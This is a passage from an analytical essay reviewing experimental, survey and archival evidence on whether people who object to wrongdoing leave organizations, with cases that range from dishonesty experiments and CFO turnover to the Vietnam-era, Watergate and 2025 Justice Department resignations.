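Government work is a useful comparison because it is not in itself moral or immoral. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang found that people in India who cheated were more likely to want a government job. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* cites their study as evidence that dishonest people choose places where cheating is easier. Hanna and Wang's measure of cheating seems to reflect behavior outside the experiment, since an earlier version of their work, cited in *Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018), linked lying about die rolls to missing work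 without a reason.

Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where the more honest people preferred public service (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2019).

Both studies concern recruits, and they suggest that we can't assume a fixed share of objectors among applicants to replace those who leave, even within one occupation. If a service has a reputation for bribes, the vacancy left by an honest official may attract someone who wants the bribes. If it has a reputation for honesty, ordinary hiring could bring in more objectors than the departures removed. Reputation can also lag years behind conduct, so an organization that has only recently started doing wrong may keep attracting scrupulous applicants for a while.

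### Honest people with dishonest partners

These experiments all concern people deciding whether to take a job. Gross and colleagues studied something closer to resignation by letting people leave a partner they were already working with.

Participants in Amsterdam played a game of 30 rounds in pairs. The first player in each pair saw a die roll and reported it. The second player saw that report, then saw a separate roll and reported it. If the two reports matched, each player got half the number in euros, so a pair of sixes was worth three euros each. The second player could guarantee a match by lying, and the first could make a match more valuable by reporting a higher number than the one rolled. Money the pair gained by lying came out of a donation to charity. In one version, with 160 participants, either player could ask for a new partner after every three rounds.

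Liars looked for other liars. They asked to separate only 3.5% of the time when both players lied, and far more often when their partner was honest. Honest first players were also more likely to stay with partners who seemed to be lying. They asked to leave 46% of the time when the partner had matched none of their three reports, but only 11% of the time when the partner had matched all three. An honest partner would match all three less than once in 200 tries, so these players could hardly have doubted that their partner was lying. Gross and colleagues call this ethical free riding, in which the honest player tells no lies but shares the proceeds of the partner's lies.

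Money explains much of why honest first players preferred dishonest partners. An honest first player could expect an extra 0.87 euros from three rounds with an honest partner and 5.25 with a dishonest one. For an honest second player, a dishonest partner raised the figure only to 1.50, and honest second players neither preferred liars nor left them more often. Of the participants Gross and colleagues classed as honest overall, 64% were free riders. The others, about a tenth of all participants, kept honest partners and left dishonest ones.

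This is evidence against the condition that objectors leave at a higher rate than other staff, but it doesn't contradict the Zurich results. The truth-tellers in Zurich avoided lying themselves, and honest players in Amsterdam never had to lie. The experiments together suggest that many people refuse to do wrong themselves but will tolerate a good deal of wrongdoing by the people they work with, especially if they profit from it. The elevator manager might keep all ten inspectors by letting the three objectors do real inspections and giving the false reports to the other seven. He would lose three of every ten false signatures but avoid three angry resignations.

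The honest players who stayed did not always remain honest. In pairs that had to stay together throughout, the odds that a player lied were 39% higher after the partner had lied than after the partner had told the truth, and they were 38% higher when players could choose to leave. The effect disappeared when the researchers made everyone change partners every three rounds. So compliance may rise as much because people copy their partners as because anyone leaves. Honest people may also influence those around them. According to *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, people who follow rules restrain joint cheating in a group. If so, when such a person leaves an office, it also loses their restraining effect on colleagues.

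When players were free to leave their partners, both players were honest in 14.5% of pairs, against 4.6% when nobody could leave. But liars who found each other coordinated better than liars who had to keep changing partners. The average pair's dishonest earnings did not differ significantly between the versions, so the honest people had separated themselves from some of the wrongdoing without measurably reducing it.

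### Leaving a group with a dishonest leader

*How Bad Apples Promote Bad Barrels* (Cialdini, Li, Samper and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test. In two experiments, group members were exposed to a leader who behaved either ethically or unethically, and then chose whether to leave. More people chose to leave the unethical leader than the ethical one. Those who chose to stay with the unethical leader were also more likely to cheat their group in a later anagram task than those who chose to leave. A two-wave survey gave similar results and suggested that people wanted to leave because of psychological distress. Cialdini and colleagues call this pattern selective attrition, a term based on Schneider's theory of how people within an organization become more alike.

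This experiment covers two conditions at once, since the objectors left at a higher rate and the remaining members behaved worse. It is the best experimental support for evaporative cooling in an organization. However, the cheating task came after the choice, so deciding to stay with a dishonest leader may have loosened some people's standards. The participants were also cheating their own group, which is different from obeying a wrongful order. An inspector who signs false reports without qualms may also cheat on his expenses, which the elevator manager would not want. Cialdini and colleagues stress this harm to the organization, which occurs even if no outsider hears of the misconduct.

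### Declining a job and leaving one

Most of the evidence concerns who accepts immoral work. There are several reasons to doubt that a person who turns down an immoral job would also resign from one.

Pay is the obvious difference between turning down work and quitting it. A participant in Zurich who stayed out gave up a few francs she had never had, while an employee who quits gives up the salary that covers her rent, and perhaps a pension that grows with every year of service. She also leaves people she likes, and may leave them with her share of the work. Pay and colleagues hold back employees whether or not they object to the work, so scruples may affect who quits less than they affect who applies.

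The Zurich experiment also could not show how people respond when a job changes gradually. Participants saw the whole job before they applied, and they applied afresh each round, with nothing to give up from the last one. In contrast, an inspector might begin by signing for one missed visit in a snowstorm, then for a quiet building that never has problems, and by autumn be signing for a whole street, without ever having been offered that job.

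Some differences between employees and applicants suggest more departures. Employees learn things that no applicant could know, and they find a general worry about an industry much harder to ignore when their own name is on a false report.

The two kinds of sorting also have different consequences. An organization that has always put objectors off never employed them, so it has no refusals to lose. One that turns to wrongdoing after hiring ordinary staff starts with the usual share of objectors, and what happens next depends on whether they leave. The entry experiments are mostly evidence about the people who will replace them.

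An experiment could close much of this gap. A researcher might hire 600 people, in 60 teams of ten, for six weeks of remote work checking safety records. Before starting, each person would play the die game and privately answer questions about a range of workplace practices, including false records. For the first three weeks, the work would be honest. Teammates would get to know one another, and each person would build up a bonus, payable if they finished the contract. In the fourth week, the manager would tell 40 of the teams to approve records nobody had checked, and each approval would reduce a donation to charity. The other 20 teams would continue the honest work, to show how many people leave without being given that instruction.

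The important step is to vary when people can leave with severance. Participants in an experiment may always withdraw, so the researcher would vary what leaving costs them. In 20 of the 40 teams, people could resign with generous severance before the first false approval. In the other 20, the severance would become available only a week later, so nearly everyone would face the order at least once. Just before the order, everyone in all 40 teams would state privately whether they would take the severance if it were available immediately.

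The researcher would observe the full staff in the delayed teams and only those who remain after the objectors leave in the early teams. The private answers would make it possible to identify the people in both kinds of team who had always meant to stay. If these people approve false records equally often with or without the objectors present, any difference between the teams comes from who left. If they approve false records more often after the objectors leave, the departures have changed how they behave. The researcher could also test recruits by filling the vacancies in half of the early teams.

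She would need many teams, because ten people who talk to each other don't provide ten independent observations. For the same reason, Gross and colleagues counted each 20-person session in their partner-choice version as one observation, which gave them only eight observations. Six weeks is also short compared with twelve years in a job, though it might be enough for people to form friendships and grow attached to a bonus.

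## Surveys and personnel records

Outside the laboratory, researchers can ask employees how they would respond to a wrongful order and why, but they seldom learn whether those who said they would leave did so. Researchers can also search employment records for who left and when, but the records rarely give an honest reason for leaving.

### What Brazilian officials said they would do

In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) surveyed Brazilian federal officials between July and September 2017 about how they would respond to harmful orders. They chose Michel Temer's presidency because officials who resisted him were plausibly resisting wrongdoing, and not just a government they had voted against. Temer had become president after the impeachment of his elected predecessor, Dilma Rousseff. In 2017 a recording appeared to show him engaging in bribery, and his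 approval rating fell to 3% in some polls.

The researchers invited 26,616 staff of 14 ministries and agencies to take a survey, and 1,695 answered every question on both motivation and sabotage. Sixteen statements measured "public service motivation", a wish to serve the public that includes compassion, commitment to public values and a willingness to make sacrifices. The officials then imagined being convinced that a policy management insisted on would seriously harm society. They rated how often they would react in various ways, from "never" to "always or almost always".

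Most of them (64%) would often or always try to talk management out of the policy, and 34% would quit. Between 24% and 38% would often engage in each of four kinds of sabotage, all done in private: not implementing the policy, persuading colleagues not to implement it, undermining it inside the agency, and informing outsiders. Only 7.5% would rarely or never do anything on the whole list.

The most motivated officials were more willing to leave and to resist. On a scale from 0 to 4, each additional point of motivation was associated with 0.7 points more voice, 0.5 more quitting and 0.2 more sabotage. Earlier studies typically found that motivated public servants are less likely than others to want to leave, so a harmful order seems to reverse that pattern.

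Schuster and colleagues worry that a bad government will gradually lose the officials who would have opposed it. Judging by their numbers, the effect on voice would be modest. Of the officials who would often quit, 79% would also speak up, compared with 56% of the rest. If all the would-be quitters left and nobody replaced them, the share of staff willing to speak up would fall from 64% to 56%. If their replacements resembled the original staff, it would fall only to 59%. The effect is smaller than in the example of the 100 staff because the would-be quitters differed much less from their colleagues than the objectors did. But if the posts stayed empty, the number of people willing to speak up in an office of 100 would drop from 64 to 37.

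It is less clear how much their leaving would reduce sabotage. Schuster and colleagues report that would-be quitters were almost four times as willing to commit it. But 40% of officials who would often commit at least one of the four acts would also quit, not much above the 34% for all officials. Quitting and sabotage may even attract somewhat different people. When the researchers analyzed the components of motivation together, willingness to make sacrifices was the most reliable predictor of quitting, while only attraction to public service predicted sabotage. They consider this merely suggestive. If it is right, a government could lose its most self-sacrificing officials and keep many of its saboteurs.

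### Why fewer people leave than say they will

Schuster and colleagues measured only intentions to quit, and they acknowledge that people who intend to leave don't always do it. Brazil's federal government could hardly function if a third of its officials really quit over a harmful policy.

The question leaves out much of what makes leaving hard. In it, the officials are already convinced that the policy is harmful, whereas a real order usually comes with a justification and some colleagues who find it reasonable. Respondents also lose nothing by saying they would quit, but actually quitting would mean giving up a permanent contract with strong protection against dismissal, and 41% of them had worked in public administration for more than twenty years. Brazil also has fewer good private jobs than the United States, as Schuster and colleagues note.

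The wording adds some doubt because people were asked how often they would quit, though they can quit each job only once. "I would quit my position" might also cover a manager who gives up her management post but keeps her permanent job, and managers were more likely than others to say they would quit.

People also like to appear principled. An official who agrees in one part of a questionnaire that public servants must act ethically may not want to admit in another that she would carry out a harmful policy. This would raise officials' stated willingness to quit, and it could also exaggerate the link between motivation and quitting, because the same wish to look good affects both answers. The response rate was only 15%, and the most motivated officials may have been the most likely to take part. Schuster and colleagues checked for this by comparing early and late respondents and found that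 late respondents were no less motivated, but the comparison leaves out people who never replied.

Selective exit depends on the difference between leaving rates, so it would not matter much if everyone exaggerated their willingness to quit by the same amount, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Officials with longer service were somewhat more willing to quit, perhaps because they were close to a pension. An official two years from retirement can act on her objection without giving up much, whereas a 35-year-old who feels just as strongly may stay. If the older official does leave, her personnel file will probably list it as a retirement.

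### Leaving the project but not the agency

In *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Taggart and Bedwell (2023) asked 12 employees of four US federal agencies that manage public land, including the Forest Service and the National Park Service, what they and their colleagues had actually done. The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, when many staff thought the administration's policies conflicted with looking after the land.

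When Taggart and Bedwell asked how people responded to policies they disagreed with, the first answer was that they voiced their disagreement. Experienced employees also said they could wait for the administration to end, as officials do in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model. Some had colleagues who left for industry or nonprofits rather than carry out certain policies.

One field-level employee received instructions that they believed contradicted both the science and the law. The employee explained this to superiors, withdrew from the project and asked for a different one. This is refusal followed by selective exit, on a very small scale. The agency's personnel records would show no departure, although the project may well have gone to someone more willing to do it. A manager could move every objector off a project this way without the records showing unusual turnover. Unlike people who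 resign, though, those objectors would still be on staff when the next dubious project arrived.

The interviewees also described sabotage by colleagues. Some had leaked monitoring data, and some had told outside groups exactly which documents to request under freedom of information law. People with more experience or higher rank knew more ways to dissent, while one newer field worker was surprised to hear that anyone could disagree with a policy. If this pattern is typical, an agency loses more resistance when a senior objector leaves than when a junior one does.

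Taggart and Bedwell spoke to twelve people, which is enough to show that these things happen but not how often. They had invited 107, and many of those who accepted did so because the subject mattered to them. Most of the twelve were current employees, so the sample largely misses people who felt strongly enough to leave.

A government that drives out objectors may also find fewer of them among its applicants. *How Polarization and Democratic Backsliding Affect Public Sector Recruitment* describes studies in Israel in which potential recruits were mostly unwilling to work under politicians they distrusted. Some planned to work for nonprofits or at other levels of government until the government changed, and others gave up on public service.

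People can distrust a politician who has done nothing wrong. An official who resigns because she dislikes a new, lawful tax policy looks the same in a personnel file as one who resigns because she won't falsify a report. A rise in resignations after an election is therefore weak evidence that anyone objected to wrongdoing. The choice of Temer's presidency reduced this problem in the Brazilian survey but did not remove it, because each official had to imagine the harmful policy for herself.

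### Finance chiefs before an accounting fraud

Corporate fraud leaves better records because a regulator investigating a company's accounts usually has to establish what the company did and when. Researchers can then check who left the company beforehand.

In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010) examined why chief financial officers (CFOs), who are supposed to watch over the accounts, go along with serious false accounting. They studied cases disclosed between 1982 and 2005 at companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had identified. In the three years before the manipulation, these companies had replaced their CFOs significantly more often than comparable companies.

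Feng and colleagues suggest that chief executives pressed their CFOs to falsify the accounts, and that CFOs who refused lost their jobs. Other evidence fits this. The CFOs' pay gave them no more incentive to inflate profits than other companies' CFOs had, and they faced substantial legal costs if they took part. The chief executives had more power than their counterparts at other companies, and their pay gave them stronger incentives to inflate profits. The SEC was also more likely to describe the chief executive than the CFO as having orchestrated the fraud in its published accounts of these cases.

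This is the closest the corporate records come to the elevator office. The people in a position to refuse depart, successors take over, and then the fraud happens. That is the right order for selective resignation, and most evidence about departures around a scandal doesn't show it. But if the chief executives dismissed the CFOs who refused, these companies carried out a purge instead. Turnover figures don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, particularly if a company lets a dismissed executive announce that she has resigned.

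The turnover might also have had nothing to do with objections. CFOs tend to leave within six to twelve months of a chief executive's departure, according to earlier research summarized in *Does a CEO turnover lead to a CFO turnover?* (Talukdar, Mollah and colleagues, 2025). A new chief executive might bring in a CFO he already knows, and a year later the two might begin to falsify the accounts. The previous CFO may have left without ever hearing of the plan. Or the business might be failing, in which case the CFO might see this before almost anyone else and take a safer job, while the chief executive is tempted to falsify the poor results.

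The SEC does not catch every fraud, so some of the comparison companies may also have committed fraud. This would matter if the SEC tends to investigate companies that keep losing CFOs, because high turnover would then partly explain why a fraud was detected rather than why it happened. Feng and colleagues were not aware of any evidence that the SEC selects cases this way.

To settle which explanation is right, a researcher would need to know what the departing CFOs had told their chief executives. Without that information, it would help to study only companies that were doing well and had kept the same chief executive for several years, because the two innocent explanations would be less likely there.

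### Directors who leave before bad news

Independent directors sit on a company's board without working for the company, and part of their job is to monitor its managers. They usually have other income, so they can leave more easily than an employee. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed the independent directors of 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010.

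Most of the 7,154 departures were routine. Directors over 69 left at about three times the rate of younger ones, because many companies have a mandatory retirement age. To identify unexpected departures, Fahlenbrach and colleagues estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, other jobs, attendance at meetings and the company's recent performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying was above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises by this definition.

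Companies did worse in the year after a surprise departure. On average, 1.57% of companies each year announced that they were correcting their accounts because of irregularities such as suspected fraud. This chance was about 0.4 percentage points higher after a surprise departure, an increase of about a quarter. The chance of a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud averaged 3.78% and was 0.9 points higher. The chance of at least one bad event, counting these two, disastrous acquisitions and sudden falls in the share price, averaged 18.8% and was about 3 points higher. Expected departures had no such effect.

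Fahlenbrach and colleagues think that these directors expected trouble and resigned to avoid it. Directors have good reason to, because earlier research found that they tend to lose seats on other boards when a company they oversee corrects its accounts or faces a fraud suit. They seem to worry less about money, since directors very rarely pay damages themselves. In a 2009 survey, 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to mentioned concerns about their liability and reputation.

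A director who leaves a company in trouble isn't necessarily an objector. One who had willingly approved false accounts would have just as much reason to leave before anyone found out. The directors' own explanations don't help much in telling the two apart. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 361 departures that didn't coincide with other company news. Among the directors whose departures were a surprise, only two cited a disagreement with management. Most of the others gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments.

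The timing also differs from that in the CFO study. Companies correct accounts they have already published, and fraud suits concern alleged past conduct, so much of the wrongdoing probably took place while the director was still on the board. The departures therefore seem to come between the misconduct and its exposure, and a director's departure can't have made an earlier fraud easier.

These departures put a little outside pressure on the companies. When a director's surprise departure became public, the share price fell by roughly 0.4% to 0.7% relative to the market. The shares continued to do worse than those of other companies over the following year, which suggests that investors had missed most of the warning. The resignation of a lower-ranking employee, such as an elevator inspector, would not move a share price.

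### What happened when directors died

If surprise departures come before bad events, the reason may be that losing a good director harms the company. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this using 124 independent directors who died in office. Directors who die haven't left because they foresaw a scandal, so if losing a director causes trouble, trouble should also follow deaths.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no significant effect of directors' deaths on operating performance or on the combined measure of bad events. The estimates for corrected accounts and lawsuits suggested slightly fewer of them after a death, but there was weak evidence that losing a director made sudden falls in the share price more likely. They concluded that, for the most part, directors were leaving because they expected bad events, and that the departures didn't cause those events.

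The test covers only 124 deaths, which are too few to show much. At the average rates, about two corrections for irregularities and five lawsuits would follow them even if the deaths had no effect. Some of the directors had been ill for a long time, which would have allowed their companies to prepare, so the researchers repeated the test with sudden deaths alone. The estimated increase in the chance of a bad event was 3.6 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero but about as large as the increase they had found after surprise departures in general. The deaths therefore don't rule out an effect of that size.

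A more basic problem for studying selective exit is that deaths remove objectors and other directors at the same rate, so on average the share of objectors does not change. Evaporative cooling therefore also predicts that random deaths will do little harm. The test is some evidence that an empty seat is not dangerous in itself, but it does not show what happens when the person who would have refused leaves.

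### Where financial advisers go after misconduct

Records of American financial advisers are unusually complete because the industry's regulator requires advisers to disclose complaints and disciplinary events, and publishes these disclosures with each adviser's job history. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers the 1.2 million people who were registered as advisers at some time between 2005 and 2015, and finds that 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory offense or a dispute that ended in the customer's favor.

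Most firms took misconduct seriously. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019), which summarizes the same research, reports that 48% of advisers left their jobs in the year after misconduct, compared with 19% of other advisers. But about half of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year, so roughly three-quarters of offenders were still working as advisers. Those who changed firms tended to join ones that employed more offenders and were less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct".

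At the strict firms, the worst advisers leave and the average improves, which is the reverse of evaporative cooling. Those advisers move to lenient firms. At Oppenheimer & Co., almost one adviser in five had a record of misconduct, compared with fewer than one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

A firm's mix of people can considerably affect how it behaves. Past offenders were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as comparable advisers at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time. Differences between firms can't explain that, so offenders seem to bring their habits with them. If this five-to-one ratio held everywhere, a firm where a fifth of the advisers had records would see about 1.6 times as much new misconduct as a firm where one in 36 did, even if the firms were otherwise identical.

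Firms with more misconduct and firms with less are unlikely to be otherwise identical. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers instead of wealthy investors, and in counties with more elderly and less educated people. Advisers were more than twice as likely to offend if their firm's executives had misconduct records. Those executives may have hired people like themselves, or they may have taught or pressured honest recruits to behave badly. The personnel records also reflect managers' preferences about whom to dismiss. After misconduct, 55% of women and 46% of men lost their jobs, although the women's misconduct had cost their firms less on average.

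The adviser records are good evidence that replacements can be less scrupulous than applicants in general. When an honest adviser leaves a lenient firm, the people most interested in the vacancy may include several whom stricter firms have just dismissed. The experiments on job choice found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. The adviser records do not show why honest advisers leave. They do not distinguish an adviser who quits because her colleagues are cheating pensioners from one who quits for better pay, so Egan and colleagues could not say whether objectors left the lenient firms at a higher rate than other advisers.

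### Did the people who stayed behave worse?

None of these studies followed the same employees before and after an objector left. The Brazilian officials described what they would do themselves, not how they would react if a colleague resigned. In the CFO study, the person who went along with the fraud was often a newcomer. Fahlenbrach and colleagues measured what happened to whole companies, and Egan and colleagues focused on advisers who had committed misconduct and where they went next.

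So the records can't separate a change in who works somewhere from a change in how the remaining people behave. There is some reason to suspect that both occur. Egan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dimmock and others, who found that fraud among brokers spreads through their networks of colleagues. But that study concerns honest people who come into contact with dishonest ones. It doesn't show that people behave worse when an honest colleague leaves, though the Amsterdam experiments make this plausible.

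The adviser records could probably answer this question. Comparing offices that lost honest advisers with offices that didn't would be misleading, because an aggressive new manager might both drive out the honest advisers and push the rest into misconduct. Studying deaths instead of departures would avoid that problem, as it did for the directors. There should be far more than 124 deaths among 1.2 million advisers. A researcher could separate the advisers who died with clean records from those who had committed misconduct, then track the colleagues who had worked beside them, excluding later hires. If those colleagues committed more misconduct after losing an honest adviser, but not after losing an offender, the honest adviser had probably been restraining them.

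A clean record is a poor measure of whether an adviser objected to wrongdoing, since many advisers with clean records would say nothing about a colleague's fraud. A better measure would require internal complaints, with names and dates, from before anyone left. Companies have these but seldom publish them, and much of what outsiders know about individual objectors comes from people who resigned and explained why.

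## Resignation and refusal in governments

Few of the senior American officials who doubted the Vietnam War resigned over it. In the preface to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which The New York Review of Books quotes, Hirschman listed their failure to resign among very different issues that he had found he could look at in the same way. He was puzzled that people in public office were extremely reluctant to resign in protest, because Americans had usually preferred leaving to arguing. They or their ancestors had left Europe, many had moved west, and those who prospered moved to better neighborhoods.

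### Dissenters at the White House

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he tried to explain what had happened to the officials who doubted the war.

Part of his answer was an old purge. In the McCarthy years, the State Department's Far East bureau had lost its best China experts, and the Kennedy administration made almost no effort to bring them back. The officers who remained knew what had happened to colleagues who reported frankly from China, so ten years later they were wary of reporting frankly from Vietnam.

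Some officials did doubt the war in the 1960s, and their superiors treated them kindly, which Thomson called "the domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to make his case as the war escalated. Thomson assumed Ball felt he had fought for what was right. The others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and the escalation went on. President Johnson is said to have greeted Bill Moyers, another doubter, at meetings with an affectionate "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own boss called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted he had enjoyed it.

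Hirschman, drawing on Thomson's essay, thought that an official dissenter loses power because his colleagues know what he will say and can discount it in advance. As in Clark, Golder and Golder's game, they also have little to fear from him if they expect him to stay. Ball did leave, in the fall of 1966. Thomson allowed that things might have gone wrong faster if Ball had left earlier or kept quiet.

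Some doubters became useful to the policy because their superiors thought they would be good at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of angry Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

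### Why staying keeps looking right

Thomson called the reasoning that kept these men in their jobs the "effectiveness" trap. An official's influence depends on his reputation for being useful, which suffers a little each time he opposes the president. It therefore seems sensible to give way on today's question and save his influence for a more important one. If he resigned, he would lose all his influence at once, and an American official has no parliamentary seat to return to.

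This argument for staying gets stronger as the policy gets worse. Suppose an official believes that he can prevent one bombing raid in twenty by staying. If the number of raids planned rises from 20 a month to 200, the number he expects to prevent rises from one to ten, so he has more reason to stay. Hirschman noticed that the more harm an organization threatens to do, the more its unhappy members feel that they must stay to prevent the worst.

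The official also has trouble finding out that he is wrong, because he never sees how many raids there would have been without him. If there are fewer than he feared, he can credit his own influence, and if there are more, he can conclude that the president needs his advice more than ever. The end of the war may also seem close. Thomson remembered getting through 1965 and 1966 believing that there would be a conference "in six months". An official who has stayed this long has also helped make earlier decisions, so resigning over the latest one would mean admitting that he may have been wrong about the others.

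Staying could still have been the better choice. An official who prevents one raid in twenty probably does more good than one who resigns and changes nothing, and the civil servants in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model are rational to wait for a new president. But officials who stay have to use their influence at some point. In the summer of 1964, Johnson told his chief advisers to prepare as wide a range of options on Vietnam as possible for him to consider after the election. This was the sort of occasion a doubter would have been saving his influence for. According to Thomson, the advisers converged on bombing the North and presented it alongside two phony alternatives, which amounted to blowing up the world and running away.

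Thomson's essay is one participant's recollection, and he was explaining his own conduct as well as other people's. His conduct doesn't look especially good in it, though, which makes the account more believable.

### The price of a public protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck looked for patterns in a much larger group, officials who resigned from the American and British governments in the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticized the government publicly and under his own name between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976) gives their main results in a law-journal *Book Review*.

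| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

In the United States, quiet resigners were almost seven times as likely as protesters to regain their former rank, but in Britain protesters did slightly better. Weisband and Franck's explanation, similar to Thomson's, was that a British minister who resigns still has a seat in Parliament, where he can explain himself and wait for another chance. They proposed a constitutional amendment under which members of Congress would fill the American cabinet and keep their seats.

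Shapiro was not persuaded. He pointed out that quiet resigners also returned more often in Britain, so part of the difference comes from the parliamentary system in general. That is true, but it doesn't explain the gap between protesters and quiet resigners within the United States. His stronger objection is that the percentages don't distinguish punishment from other reasons a protester may never return, such as his party losing the next election or his no longer wanting a government job.

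The number of protesters also seems to be small. Weisband and Franck found that 11.8% of American protesters returned to government in any capacity. That figure matches four people out of 34, and the 3% who regained their rank matches one. Even so, if protesters had done as well as quiet resigners, about seven of the 34 would have regained their rank, so the gap is probably not just luck.

If protest harms officials this much, those who hope to return to government will leave without giving their reasons. The public will then learn nothing from their departure, and outside pressure will be less likely. A reviewer for Time compared departing American officials to guests too polite to say they have been to a bad party. There were exceptions. According to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017), some officials resigned on principle over the invasion of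 Cambodia. In the early 1990s the diplomat George Kenney resigned publicly over American policy in Bosnia, and three others followed him.

### The firing of Archibald Cox

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Shapiro says he resigned too, while The Intercept says he was dismissed. The order then passed to the solicitor general, Robert Bork, who opposed it as well but carried it out.

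Bork later told Congress that, whatever he did, the White House would have got rid of Cox. He thought that if he had resigned too, the department's other senior officials would have followed and left it in chaos. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had advised him to stay in office if he fired Cox.

So far this matches the elevator story, in that two objectors left and a third man did what they had refused to do. But here the departures put Nixon under heavy outside pressure. Shapiro credits Richardson and Ruckelshaus with helping to start the House's impeachment investigation, bring about the appointment of a new special prosecutor and force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes. He also credits Bork, who kept Cox's staff at work and appointed the new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, on workable terms.

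Bork stayed for much the same reason as the Vietnam officials, but in his case the benefits were soon visible. Those benefits may also have depended on the two men who left, because without the outcry over their departure, Nixon would have had little reason to put up with another special prosecutor.

### The case against New York's mayor

In early 2025 Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, faced federal charges of accepting illegal campaign contributions and bribes of free or discounted travel. He had pleaded not guilty. On February 10, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, directed prosecutors in Manhattan to drop the case. According to *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (Sassoon, 2025), the order directed Sassoon to dismiss the indictment "without prejudice", which would let the Justice Department bring the charges again.

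On February 12, Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the Manhattan office, wrote an eight-page letter to the attorney general, Pam Bondi. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Order to Drop Adams Case Fuels Resignations in DC, NYC* (2025) reported that she saw no good-faith reason to drop the case. She offered to resign if Bondi would not reconsider, according to Lawfare, and Bove accepted the next day.

The two sides described the order differently. PBS's *Federal prosecutor resigns after refusing DOJ order* reports that Bove's original reason was to free Adams to help with President Trump's immigration crackdown and to campaign for reelection. Sassoon alleged that at a meeting on January 31, Adams's lawyers had "repeatedly urged what amounted to a quid pro quo", which Adams's side denied. In *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III*, Bove (2025) called the prosecution politically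 motivated and wrote that the charges depended on "extremely aggressive" legal theories. But ABA Journal's *Senior DOJ officials resign after order to drop case* points out that his order had said the dismissal was not based on the evidence or the legal theories.

Bove's letter, also published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), accused Sassoon of losing sight of her oath by suggesting she had her own discretion to interpret the Constitution. The argument behind this is serious, since voters can remove a president but not a prosecutor. Shapiro made a similar point in praising Dean Acheson, who left the Roosevelt administration quietly in 1933. Acheson would not carry out the president's economic policy, but he thought voters had chosen Roosevelt to decide it.

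This argument applies better to policy than to a bargain over criminal charges, which is what Sassoon believed she had been asked to approve. Her resignation is also hard to attribute to dislike of the administration, since it had recently chosen her for the post and she had clerked for the conservative Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia.

Her departure was partly a resignation and partly a dismissal, because Bove gave her refusal as his reason for accepting her resignation. He also put the prosecutors who had worked on the case on leave. One of them, Hagan Scotten, resigned without having refused anything. He wrote in *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney* that Sassoon had never asked him to file the motion, but that he entirely agreed with her. The order had meanwhile reached a unit in Washington, and two senior officials who oversaw that unit also resigned. At least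 seven prosecutors left in all.

The department filed the motion on February 14, four days after the order. A career prosecutor in the Washington unit agreed to sign it, reportedly to protect his colleagues' jobs. In the example of the 100 staff, an order that needed only one signature was the easiest to carry out. This order also needed only one, and seven resignations did little more than delay it.

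Bove still needed a court's permission to drop the charges. On April 2, Judge Dale Ho dismissed them with prejudice, so the department could never revive them. Adams avoided a trial, but the administration could no longer use the case to pressure him. One of the main complaints about the original terms was that they allowed this. The resignation letters had put the alleged bargain on record before the judge ruled, but he might well have ruled the same way without them, because the terms of the order were suspicious enough on their own.

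### Later departures

On February 25, 2025, 21 employees of the U.S. DOGE Service, a government technology office, resigned together. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, includes them in a count of 72 public protest resignations across the government. The 21 wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems or put Americans' sensitive data at risk. They also objected to being questioned about their political loyalty and to the dismissal of colleagues. Because the office was losing people to dismissals as well as protest resignations, the resignations alone would not explain it if the staff later proved more compliant.

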